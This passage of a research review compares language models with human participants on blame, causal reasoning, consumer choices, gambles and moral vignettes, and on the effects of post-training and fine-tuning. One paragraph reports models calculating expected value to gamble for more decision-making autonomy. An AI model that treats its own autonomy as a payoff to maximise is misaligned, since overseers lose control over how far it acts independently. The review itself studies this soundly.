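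A model could also produce this pattern by applying the same rule to both outcomes. Suppose two contestants have strengths of 8 and 2 and both make 50% effort, exerting forces of 4 and 1. If the box weighs 6, they fail. The force formula gives the weaker contestant more blame (9 against 6), but the formula for both contestants' possible effort gives the stronger one far more (8.7 against 1.3), because only the stronger one could have exerted much more force. If the box weighs 4, they succeed, and both formulas give the stronger contestant more credit. A model that always used force would therefore agree with people more about successes than about failures, even if it had no special difficulty imagining a different result.

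The correlations for Llama-3.1-405B, the largest of the open models, are consistent with this explanation. For credit, its ratings correlated at 0.79 with force, 0.81 with the possible effort of both contestants and 0.82 with the ensemble, so we can't tell from the successes which formula it follows. For blame, the correlations were 0.62 with force, 0.21 with possible effort and 0.38 with the ensemble.

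Some small or old models had a more basic problem. Qwen2.5-7B's blame ratings correlated with the force formula at −0.78, so it usually gave more blame to the contestant who had contributed more. It seems to have given a high number to whoever did most of the lifting, whether the question was about blame or credit. Because of this apparent misreading, its blame ratings are weak evidence of how it weighs effort against force.

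In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied decisions that participants made themselves, rather than stories about other people. Pairs of players chose how far to go along a path where both the reward and the risk of being caught by a predator increased. The midpoint of their choices determined the result, and each player then divided the credit or blame. Okada and colleagues compared 764 people with 800 players simulated with Llama-3.3-70B, using personas that made them more or less cautious.

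Of the three formulas, the one that gives some weight to the partner's outcome fitted both people and simulated players best. It was the best fit for 68% of people and 53% of simulated players, and the average weight on the partner was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for the model. But in reaching compromises, people moved towards a distant partner and responded to the partner's last move, while simulated players moved only weakly towards a distant partner and showed no detectable response to the last move. This is good evidence that the same formula can fit two groups best even when their processes differ, at least for one model with assigned personas.

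The groups also differed on blame. Both people and simulated players took more responsibility when they had chosen a riskier position than their partner. For people, this tendency was stronger after the pair had been caught than after a success, but for simulated players it was weaker.

### Two causes of one effect

Suppose a train can be late because of a signal fault or because the driver is ill, and neither makes the other more likely. If someone knows the train is late and then learns that the driver is ill, they should think a signal fault less likely, since the illness already accounts for the delay. This is called explaining away. If they don't know whether the train is late, learning that the driver is ill should not change how likely they think a signal fault is. Changing that estimate is a Markov violation, because it treats two independent causes as connected. People tend to explain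 away too little, and they often commit Markov violations.

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 language models 11 judgement tasks with this structure. The tasks and the human answers came from an earlier experiment in which 48 undergraduates read stories about the economy, the weather or society. The stories name two causes of one effect but do not give the probability of either cause or how reliably it produces the effect. Without this information, no answer from 0 to 100 is uniquely correct, so the answers reveal what people and models assume.

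Dettki and colleagues fitted this formula to each model's answers and to people's:

probability of the effect = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 when a cause is present and 0 when it is absent, and m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes. The parameter b is the chance that the effect happens with neither cause present. In the train example, it covers any causes the story leaves out, such as a passenger blocking the doors.

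People's answers implied weaker causes and more influence from unmentioned ones than most models' answers did. Dettki and colleagues measure how closely a person or model keeps to the stated causes by subtracting b from the average strength of the two causes. Most models scored higher than people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum of 1. Most models also explained away more strongly than people and committed almost no Markov violations. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), which used the same tasks with older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 explained away but GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not.

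Allowing for unmentioned causes can weaken explaining away, so people's answers may be more sensible than they look. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a signal fault and a 50% chance that the driver is ill. The table shows the probability of a signal fault, given that the train is late, under two sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Driver well | Driver ill | Explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong causes, nothing unmentioned (m = 0.9, b = 0) | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
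| Weaker causes, some unmentioned (m = 0.6, b = 0.3) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The second result is close to the human figure of about 0.1. Someone who thinks other things could have delayed the train is less sure of a signal fault to begin with, so the driver's illness has less to explain away. Allowing for other causes cannot account for the Markov violations, because the formula treats the two causes as independent whatever the value of b. The violations may be mistakes, or people may suspect that something unmentioned affects both causes.

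A correlation would have hidden much of this difference. In a companion study, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, Dettki (2025) found that the best models' answers correlated with people's at about 0.85. She also fitted the formula to 10 of the tasks at a time and used it to predict answers on the one left out. It accounted for 94% of the variation in people's answers, and up to 99% for the best model. Since the formula fit both well, much of the difference between people and models lay in what they assumed about the causes.

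These findings fit both accounts. Unmentioned causes are not explicit features, and keeping to the stated causes also follows a rule. But nothing in the tasks sets one intuition against another, so models and people can diverge clearly without such a conflict. The gap may also depend on how each group interpreted the instructions, which did not say whether to consider other causes. Researchers could test this by telling both groups that other causes exist. If the models' answers then came close to people's, the original gap would be due more to how the models interpreted the task than to how they reason about causes.

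### Choosing between cheap and expensive products

Some formulas also allow the weights to change with the setting. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, used one from a recent economic theory of how people choose between products:

value = α_Q × quality − α_P × price

Suppose a fancy jar of jam costs 3 dollars more than a standard one and scores 20 points higher for quality. A shopper buys the fancy jar if 20α_Q is greater than 3α_P. According to the theory, a farm shop leads people to think of jam as a treat, so they give more weight to quality and less to price, while a convenience store has the opposite effect.

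Sun and colleagues built a set of 140,000 product choices to test whether language models show the same change. Each question offered a standard and a premium product, usually with a cue that suggested either pleasure or practicality, such as paying with a gift card or from a checking account. They varied the price and quality in small steps to measure how much each affected a model's choice.

All 12 models chose the premium product more often when the cue suggested pleasure than when it suggested practicality, on average more than twice as often. These choices alone would make the models look human, but the theory also predicts less sensitivity to price and more to quality. Sun and colleagues measured both sensitivities in 10 of the models and found both predicted changes in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue, when about 25% would be expected if each sensitivity had gone up or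 down at random. Another 12% showed the reverse of both changes, and 62% showed one predicted change but not the other. Counted separately, 57% of the changes were in the predicted direction, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

Sun and colleagues conclude that models and people have different decision mechanisms. This is a reasonable reading, but it depends on the theory being right about people, since nobody gave the same questions to a human sample. If people also changed their choices here without changing the weights in the predicted way, they would not differ from the models in this respect. Sun and colleagues also stress that making the same choices is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

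One of their results fits the explicit-feature account well. When four Qwen models reasoned step by step, all four changed both weights as predicted for one type of cue, which was close to an instruction to focus on enjoyment or on practical trade-offs, but their changes were inconsistent for subtler cues. The models' choices are harder to reconcile with the idea that they reason by rule. A model that only compared price with quality would ignore where the money came from, but paying with a gift card made the models 36% more likely to choose the premium product.

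### Choosing between gambles

Gambles provide a simpler test because there is an obvious rule, to choose the option with the higher expected value, and the text states everything needed to apply it. Suppose someone can take 5 dollars for certain or a 50% chance of 12 dollars. Someone following the rule would gamble, because the gamble's expected value is 0.5 × 12, or 6 dollars, but many people prefer the certain 5 dollars.

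Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, compared models with people on 9,831 problems of this kind, each answered by at least 15 participants. They asked the models to predict what a person would choose, to predict the percentage of people who would choose each option, or to make the choice themselves. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about one person's choice, its predictions correlated with the expected-value rule at 0.94, while people's choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.61.

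Asking GPT-4o to choose as a participant gave almost the same results, 0.93 with the rule and 0.61 with people, whereas in the dilemmas about reporting a relative's crime it mattered more whose choice the model had to give. The prompts may have contributed to the gap because they described the choice as made "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". Taking this goal literally would favour calculating expected values.

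Models that answered without reasoning first followed the rule much less closely. GPT-4-Turbo's immediate predictions correlated with the rule at 0.41 and with people's choices at 0.60. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 formulas from research on human decisions to these predictions. The best-fitting formula took probabilities at face value most of the time and ignored them in a minority of cases. This counts against the explicit-feature account, because the probabilities are explicit features that anyone judging the gambles needs.

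People also expect others to be more rational than those others really are, and models match people well on that point. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked models to compare 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing it over two other sweets together suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97, and people's ranking correlated at 0.98 with formulas that assume rational choosers. A simulated participant might therefore be good at interpreting other people's choices but bad at choosing as people do.

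### Newer models and expected value

Step-by-step reasoning has made many newer models follow the expected-value rule even more closely. Ge and colleagues tested 20 models, and the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the rule at 0.86 or higher. No leading model correlated with people above 0.42. People's choices barely correlated with the rule (0.14), probably because the study used only three pairs of gambles, which brought out the ways people depart from it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also reports that models' choices follow expected value more sharply with step-by-step thinking turned on.

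Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured the change across generations of OpenAI models. They offered each model a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount from 5 to 15 tokens. On average, GPT-4.1 began to prefer the guaranteed amount at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Because the offers rose by whole tokens, the expected-value rule would produce a result of about 9.5.

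Many answers to more realistic scenarios, including ones about medicine, education and the model's own autonomy, follow the same rule. Added context changed the choices of older Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models in 5 to 13 of the scenarios and token games, depending on the model, but changed their successors' choices in at most one. In one scenario, a model could accept a system that let it make 34 of every 100 decisions independently, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated the gamble's expected value as 45 and took it.

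This is the clearest evidence that some recent models reason by rule, but it is only indirect evidence about simulated participants, because Mikaelson and colleagues asked the models for their own choices and had no human sample. Stated legal or moral constraints had very little effect on most of the new models. That is a problem for the explicit-feature account, unless the account covers only features that a model can put into a calculation.

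Claude Opus 5 is an exception, as it was more cautious than the numbers alone would predict in nine of 13 realistic scenarios, especially where its own autonomy, influence or resources were at stake. Offered a similar choice about its autonomy, it took the certain option and wrote that trust should grow with a track record and not depend on a coin flip. Advanced models therefore do not have to reduce every choice to expected value, but a model that considers other factors may still weigh them differently from people. To find out whether Opus 5 is a better simulated participant, researchers would need to give it the gambles that Liu and colleagues used and ask it to predict what people would choose.

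## How judgements within one study relate to each other

A formula fitted to one judgement shows how much each fact counts towards it. But most psychology studies ask for several judgements of the same case, and psychologists often care most about how these are related. Suppose participants rate both how greedy the cashier is and how wrong her theft was. If people condemn thieves because of their motives, participants who rate her as greedier should also rate the theft as more wrong.

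A model can match people's average answer to every question without reproducing this link. In an invented example, four people rate her greed at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the wrongness of the theft at 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. Four replies from a model give the same greed ratings, but the corresponding wrongness ratings are 3, 5, 2 and 4. The averages and spreads are the same for each question. However, the two ratings correlate perfectly among the people and not at all among the model's replies, so a researcher with only the simulated data would reject a theory that fits the human ratings exactly.

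Links between judgements also help to show what a question measures. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) uses the term "nomological network" for the relationships that give a psychological measure its meaning, and reports that in language models these relationships can appear, disappear or even reverse depending on the task. In simulations of Milgram's obedience experiment, where an authority tells participants to give someone electric shocks, models with a highly agreeable persona disobeyed much earlier than models with no persona.

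### Motives and moral character

Wu and Dreher could examine links of this kind because all 867 people in their two human samples, and every simulated participant, rated both Dr Bauer's motives and character. Most models ranked Bauer's character much as people did, but their motive ratings were quite different. On average across the four versions of the story, the models rated Bauer's wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did and sense of duty 0.70 points higher, but self-interest 0.91 points lower and hostility 1.07 points lower.

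The gap in hostility is widest when Bauer goes to a newspaper. The table compares this version with the one where Bauer keeps silent, using answers from 125 people and from the models to the same wording.

| Rater | Hostility: silent | Hostility: newspaper | Self-interest: silent | Self-interest: newspaper | Character: silent | Character: newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.06 | 3.68 | 3.80 | 3.56 | 2.70 | 3.38 |
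| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.38 | 1.32 | 3.05 | 2.16 | 3.46 | 4.36 |
| GPT-4o | 1.61 | 1.76 | 2.73 | 2.12 | 2.53 | 4.51 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.06 | 2.18 | 4.78 | 2.28 | 1.95 | 3.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.55 | 2.63 | 2.14 | 2.32 | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.84 | 1.67 | 4.64 | 1.70 | 2.19 | 4.55 |

On average, people rated going to the newspaper as both fairly dutiful (4.08) and fairly hostile. Every model rated it as more dutiful and less hostile than people did, so the models' ratings were much less ambivalent. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Llama-3.1-8B still rated it about 1.1 points more hostile than silence, compared with 1.6 points for people. The other three models rated the two almost equally hostile.

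Wu and Dreher estimated how strongly each motive was associated with the character rating, holding the other motives and the story version constant. Among people, each extra point of hostility was associated with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. In most models, the difference ranged from 0.07 points lower to 0.01 points higher. The association was significantly weaker than in people for four of the five models, and for Gemini-2.5-Pro the difference from people narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051).

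Even in people, the link between hostility and character is small. Someone who rated Bauer's hostility at 4 instead of 2 would typically rate Bauer's character only about 0.3 points lower. The GPT-4o result also depends on sample size. When Wu and Dreher cut the model's sample to the size of the human ones, its difference from people was significant in only 59% of tests. Self-interest was linked to character about equally in people and models. The differences in average motive ratings are therefore stronger evidence that models diverge from people than the differences in links.

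It is also unclear whether the links between judgements should be the same in models as in people. Among people, the link reflects differences between individuals, since those who suspect Bauer of malice tend to think less of Bauer. A single model's replies differ mainly because of random sampling, since the persona details (age, gender and student status) had little effect on the ratings. This random variation need not follow the same pattern as disagreement between people, even if the model's average judgements are accurate. A more direct test would be to state in the story that Bauer wants to ruin Schmitt, and check whether the character ratings fall by the same amount in people and models.

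Wu and Dreher also acknowledge that they did not preregister their analyses and that many model ratings were at the top of the scale, which can distort the estimated links. Their comparison of the two human samples is especially uncertain. Participants whose text said they had heard about the events some time afterwards rated Bauer's sense of duty 0.34 points lower than participants whose text presented the events as recent. No model's rating changed by more than 0.07 between the two wordings. But the two human samples came from separate studies that recruited participants differently, and their average ages were 49 and 34, so the wording may not explain the human difference.

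### From blame to penalty

A judgement about someone can also affect a decision about how to treat them. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) used stories about two patients who need the same donated kidney. Patient B has a habit that can damage the kidneys, such as smoking or heavy drinking, and patient A does not. The study covered 12 models, seven of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The human answers came from an earlier study.

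In one set of stories, patient A has received the kidney because of B's habit, and participants rate how responsible B is for the habit, for the organ failure and for missing the transplant. In another set, B has given up the habit and both patients have the same prospects. Participants choose A or B, or leave the decision to chance, and then answer questions about fairness and fault.

| Judgement | People | Models |
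|---|---|---|
| B is responsible for the habit (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| B is responsible for the organ failure (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| B is responsible for missing the transplant (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Missing the transplant is B's own fault (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 2.90 |
| Deciding by B's habit is unfair (1 to 7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| Leaves the decision to chance | 29% | 83% |

People and models agreed about B's responsibility for the habit and differed only slightly about the illness and the missed transplant. With reasoning on, models matched people on all three. People and models differed much more over whether to treat B worse because of that responsibility. Most people (67.6%) gave the kidney to patient A, while most models nearly always left the choice to chance. Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A and never chose at random.

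The second set of stories also varied whether B could have known about the risk, which makes the averages in the last three rows harder to interpret. This barely changed people's answers, but the models' ratings of B's responsibility for the organ failure fell from 5.07 out of 7 when B knew to 2.08 when B had no easy way to find out. The clearest comparison therefore comes from the stories where B knew. There, the models' responsibility rating was close to the human average of 5.17, but the models still rated a decision based on the habit as unfair (5.30) and gave the kidney to A in only 24% of trials.

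Blame had some influence on the models' decisions, because the share choosing A fell to 7.5% when B could not easily have known. The models also responded far more than people did to a fact that the text states outright. This counts against the claim that models follow human judgement on explicit features, unless the claim applies only to features that people treat as decisive.

Hosseini and colleagues had only average human answers for each version of the story, so they could not check whether the people who blamed B most were also the ones who gave the kidney to A. The study compares averages at successive steps, not how each person's answers were linked. The models' rate of random choice also depended on the question format, falling from 83% to 64% when each question came in a separate conversation. The published prompts do not assign a persona or ask how a person would answer, so some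 of the gap may be between people's judgements and the models' own, as with the dilemmas about loyalty and fairness. A prompt that asked for a participant's answer might reduce the gap.

### Weak links without a moral conflict

Links between judgements can also differ when a case involves no moral conflict. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people work out what someone asking a "why" question wants to know. Someone who asks "Why did Sally open the window?" may want to know why Sally opened it and not Frank, why she opened it at all, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. The right answer depends on which alternative the questioner has in mind.

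About 200 people read 15 short everyday scenarios. One group chose the alternative they thought the questioner meant. Three other groups saw the same alternatives: one chose what could happen next, another what was closest to the actual event, and the third what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead best predicted what people thought the questioner meant. The percentages of people choosing each alternative for these two judgements correlated at 0.82, with the first accounting for 67% of the variation in the second.

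Besch and Gerstenberg put the same questions to four models, 50 times each. The same link accounted for 37% of the variation in GPT-5.2's choices, 31% in Llama-3.1-70B's, 16% in Mistral-7B's and 3% in Qwen2.5-7B's. GPT-5.2 and Llama often matched people on the separate questions. Llama's most common choice of what the questioner meant matched people's in 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2's in 10, and both models matched people in 11 on what could have happened instead. A researcher who checked each question separately would have missed much of the difference.

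In a stricter test, a model's answers about what could have happened predicted its choice of meaning worse than treating all three alternatives as equally likely. This doesn't show that there is no link, because the test heavily penalises confident errors. If a prediction gives 98% to one alternative and 1% to each of the others, one miss lowers the score by more than three correct predictions raise it. Models that repeat almost the same answer 50 times produce very confident predictions, so their lack of variety probably explains part of the poor result. The study also used few scenarios, and two of its four models are small.

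Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found links in models that were missing in people. They gave 37 models the background details of 263 Lithuanian employees and the 68-question survey those employees had answered. Employees with better attitudes to change at work were more engaged in their jobs, and more engaged employees rated their own performance higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in attitudes was associated with a 0.42 increase in engagement, and the same increase in engagement with a 0.39 increase in performance. The indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement is the product of these two figures, 0.16.

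The models reproduced the direction of this chain. But the simulated data also showed significant results for four of seven other chains that were not significant among the employees. A sample of 263 can miss weak effects, so some of these chains may be real. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found stronger evidence of a mismatch when they fitted a formula to the simulated answers and used it to make predictions about real employees. It did worse than guessing the average every time, while a formula fitted to other employees explained 28% of the variation. So a simulated survey could give plausible answers to every question and still mislead a researcher about which attitudes go with which outcomes.

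### Competing intuitions or charitable answers

Both moral studies involve competing considerations. A colleague who goes to the press may be doing a duty but also betraying the team, and a patient may be to blame for an illness but still deserve an equal chance of treatment. The results fit the claim that models diverge from people in such cases. But developers also train models to be kind and fair, and a habit of giving charitable answers could produce the same results even if the models had no difficulty weighing competing considerations.

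In the whistleblower ratings, Gemini-2.5-Pro and gpt-oss-120b seem to have matched Bauer's motives to the act, attributing good motives for reporting fraud and selfish ones for ignoring it. They rated the Bauer who keeps silent as almost a point more self-interested than people did, and rated Bauer's character lower. General charity does not explain this pattern well, because models that were simply kinder than people should also have been kinder to the silent Bauer. Some of the responsibility judgements about lifting a box similarly relied on a single rule.

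A narrower reluctance to attribute malice fits better, because every model rated Bauer's hostility lower than people did even when Bauer kept silent. The average gap was 0.57 points for silence and 1.77 for the newspaper. The claim about competing intuitions predicts a wider gap for the newspaper because people's view of Bauer is more mixed there. A reluctance to attribute malice also predicts it, because people saw little malice in silence and the models had little room to go lower on a scale that stopped at 1.

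Hosseini and colleagues argue that post-training cannot fully explain the kidney decisions. Besides avoiding the choice, the models rated a decision based on B's habit as unfair, and turning reasoning on made random choice slightly more common (88% against 81.5%). The researchers also examined the written reasoning or explanations of five configurations. In 97% of trials where a model rated B highly responsible but chose at random, the text acknowledged B's responsibility and then cited fairness.

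These findings count against a simple refusal to answer, but post-training could also teach a principle of equal treatment, which the models would then cite. The written reasons may not be what produced the choice. Some avoidance is also likely, because five of the models still selected the third option in 59% of trials when it was "decline to choose", compared with 79% when it was "decide randomly". However, models do not avoid every choice between patients. In earlier work by the same team, they rarely chose to flip a coin when the patients differed in age, general health or number of dependants. They seem especially unwilling to use blame as a reason.

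Neither explanation is needed for the why-questions or the employee survey, which contain no moral conflict and little occasion for charity. Competing intuitions may make the links between a model's judgements less like those between people's judgements, but the links can also be wrong when no intuitions compete.

A story with plain malice and no competing duty would help to separate the two explanations for the whistleblower ratings. For example, Bauer could invent a fraud to get an innocent colleague dismissed. If models still rated Bauer's hostility well below the human average, that would point to a tendency to underrate malice even without a competing duty. If their ratings matched people's in this story but not in the newspaper version, the mixture of motives would be the more likely cause.

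## Evidence on causes from training and internal processing

Post-training may have taught models to give charitable answers, but there are other possible reasons why they diverge from people. Four of them make predictions that researchers can test:

- Text may record stated reasons better than unstated reactions. Someone who explains online why the cashier was wrong to steal will probably mention the sum, but may leave out a flash of sympathy for her brother. Base models should then already diverge from people on conflict items, and training on people's actual choices should help.
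- Post-training may reward one defensible answer. Assistants should then match people less well than base models do, especially where people behave in ways that few would defend.
- Written reasoning may favour rules. The same model should then move away from people when it reasons step by step, mainly where a rule is easy to state.
- Models may generalise from similar wording. They should then do well on material that resembles their training text and badly when a small edit changes its meaning, whether or not intuitions compete.

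Several of these explanations could be true at once, and one result can fit more than one of them. The best evidence comes from changing only the training, the prompt or the model's internal activity.

### Base models and assistants

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, ran the largest test of post-training. They built Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw and every response. Binz and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to each response, given the transcript up to that point.

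The score is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's response. Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, post-trained models almost always predicted people worse than their base models did. The average drop (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects are small. If the scores were normally distributed, a d of 0.11 would mean that the base and post-trained models' scores overlapped by about 96%.

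The loss has grown with each generation of the Qwen family. For instruction-following models it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. This trend is only a correlation, since Qwen's developers changed many things between generations. Comparing a model before and after post-training is closer to an experiment.

Post-training also makes answers more uniform, which could worsen a model's scores even if it still ranked the answers in the same order. Suppose 60% of people would report a theft. A model that gives reporting a probability of 0.6 has an average score of 0.67, while a model that gives it 0.95 scores 1.23, where lower is better. Reporting is the more likely answer in both models, so both would be right about 60% of people. Binz and colleagues therefore also counted how often each model's most likely answer matched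 the person's. Post-trained models did worse on this measure too, so greater certainty can't be the whole explanation.

The loss appeared in every type of experiment. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives averages of 0.18 for experiments on language, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Many of these tasks involve no competing intuitions, such as deciding whether strings like "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words. Among the experiments added since an earlier version of the collection, Binz and colleagues list only two as moral judgement: a large set of driverless-car dilemmas and the study of omissions by Cheung and colleagues.

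Binz and colleagues also tested personas by adding facts such as the participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results to the start of the transcript. This made almost no difference to the predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. The participant's earlier responses may already have provided much of the same information, so a persona might still help predict someone's first answer.

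### Games with and without a history

Post-training does not always make predictions worse. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well the base model and the assistant in each of 120 pairs predicted human decisions in games. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. Shapira and colleagues checked which model's predicted probabilities correlated better with what people did, and left out pairs in which neither model predicted people reasonably well.

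| Human decisions | Pairs where the base model did better | Pairs where the assistant did better |
|---|---|---|
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts predictions towards behaviour that people approve of. This helps in games played once, where human choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone). Assistants' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models. In games with several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and return favours, and assistants predicted this less well than base models did. Post-training can't simply have damaged the models' knowledge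 of people, since assistants would then have done worse in games played once too.

The prompt's description of the task doesn't explain the gap either. When Shapira and colleagues asked the models to predict what a human would do in bargaining and negotiation, the base model still did better in 105 of 108 comparisons.

The results may also arise because base models are better at continuing a record. After the first round, the prompt contains the player's earlier choices, and a model can predict the next one from their pattern. The Psych-201 transcripts also contain such a record. This could help explain why Binz and colleagues found a loss from post-training in every type of experiment, while Shapira and colleagues found a gain on lotteries. However, the two teams also scored predictions differently, and negative log-likelihood penalises overconfidence that a correlation does not measure.

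Most simulated participants read one vignette and answer once, so they have no record of earlier responses to continue. This is more like the first round of bargaining, where assistants did better. Replacing an assistant with a base model because of the Psych-201 results could therefore make a vignette study worse.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Researchers can test the effect of written reasoning by turning it on and off in the same model. The effect is clear for gambles, where models that reason first usually follow expected value more closely. *Sparks of Rationality* reports that with reasoning on, Qwen3-4B, a small model, began accepting gambles almost exactly where their expected value passed the guaranteed amount. The model took stated probabilities at face value and gave losses little more weight than gains.

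*Sparks of Rationality* also compares two ways of making Qwen3-4B fearful. When the prompt told the model to feel mild fear, it never gambled, however good the odds. When the researchers instead added a pattern associated with fear to the model's internal activity, it gambled less but still responded to the payoff, which is closer to how frightened people behave. The model seems to have treated the fear in the prompt as an instruction to avoid risk, and the same could happen when a persona includes emotions.

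Rules do not explain all of the model's choices. It strongly preferred a gamble with known odds of 50% to one with unknown odds, even though neither had a clearly higher expected value. People also prefer known odds, but less strongly than the model did.

The evidence on moral judgements is mixed. In one of the models Sauter and Schirmer tested, reasoning weakened the effects of both stated benefits and close relationships. In the kidney study, reasoning brought models closer to people on responsibility but not on who should get the kidney. The larger loss for reasoning models in Psych-201 is not evidence about the effect of written reasoning, because the models there assigned probabilities to people's responses without writing anything first.

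### Centaur and how far it generalises

Further training can also make a model behave more like people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, or training it further, on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The fine-tuning left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of their number.

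Centaur's average negative log-likelihood on participants left out of its training data was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models that psychologists had designed for each experiment. This means that Centaur gave the person's actual choice a typical probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the designed models in all but one experiment.

Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on changed tasks. It still predicted people's choices better than Llama did when a familiar game had a new story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships, and when a choice between two options became a choice between three. It also outperformed Llama on logical reasoning, which was absent from its training data, and did well on moral decisions. In the later Psych-201 paper, Centaur again predicted people better on tasks outside its training set, with an average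 d of 0.28.

Liu and Ding (2025) question what Centaur learned. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, they replaced the task instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time. They argue that Centaur should then have predicted J, but on all four tasks tested it still predicted people's real choices better than the designed cognitive models did. On two of the tasks, it beat them even when the prompt contained only the earlier choices.

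The misleading instruction is a weaker test than it looks, because Centaur's task is to predict what a participant will choose, not to follow the prompt. Anyone who saw the participant choosing other letters would also stop expecting J. Still, Liu and Ding show that patterns in earlier choices can account for much of Centaur's success. In their tests, Centaur also did significantly better with the original text, so it was using some of the other information there.

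Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this on smaller models they had fine-tuned in the same way. They kept participants' choices but replaced the details of what participants saw, and of the feedback they got, with generic placeholders. This destroyed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. The models therefore didn't rely on earlier choices alone, although the unfamiliar look of the edited transcripts may have caused some of the damage.

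Oh and Gobet also found a limit to generalisation. On experiments from the training set, model size hardly mattered, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion. On 18 new experiments, the models differed far more, and only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning. The models had learned a lot about particular kinds of experiment, but much of it did not transfer to new ones. Centaur's weak response to the reworded moral scenarios also suggests limited generalisation.

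Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than producing a series of choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one of two options pays out 80% of the time until the odds suddenly swap. A program that always repeats the player's last choice will predict most choices correctly, because people rarely switch, but it will never switch when it plays by itself.

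When Centaur played this game using its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs never changed its choice. Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur's behavior in this game with simulated data from a standard learning formula, not with people. In another game, which tests whether players explore more when they have more turns left, they found that Centaur did not reproduce the human pattern. The 2025 Centaur paper, however, reports that Centaur earned about as much as people in that game and explored to a similar degree. The disagreement is unresolved because the two teams measured exploration differently.

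Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, citing its recall of implausibly long strings of digits and its superhuman reaction times (Science, 2025). Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A researcher who only needs realistic answers could accept such a model, but would still need Centaur to produce them without being given a real person's earlier answers.

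### Fine-tuning and the Knobe effect

The Knobe effect is a counterexample to the idea that post-training removes human intuitions, which would mean that assistants show fewer of them than base models. People are much more inclined to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is good, even if the person responsible foresaw it and didn't care either way. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Most people say he killed them intentionally.

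Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave base models and their fine-tuned versions 80 such scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. Each model rated every scenario 283 times, from 0 (not intentional) to 10 (fully intentional). The table shows how much higher the average rating was for harmful side effects.

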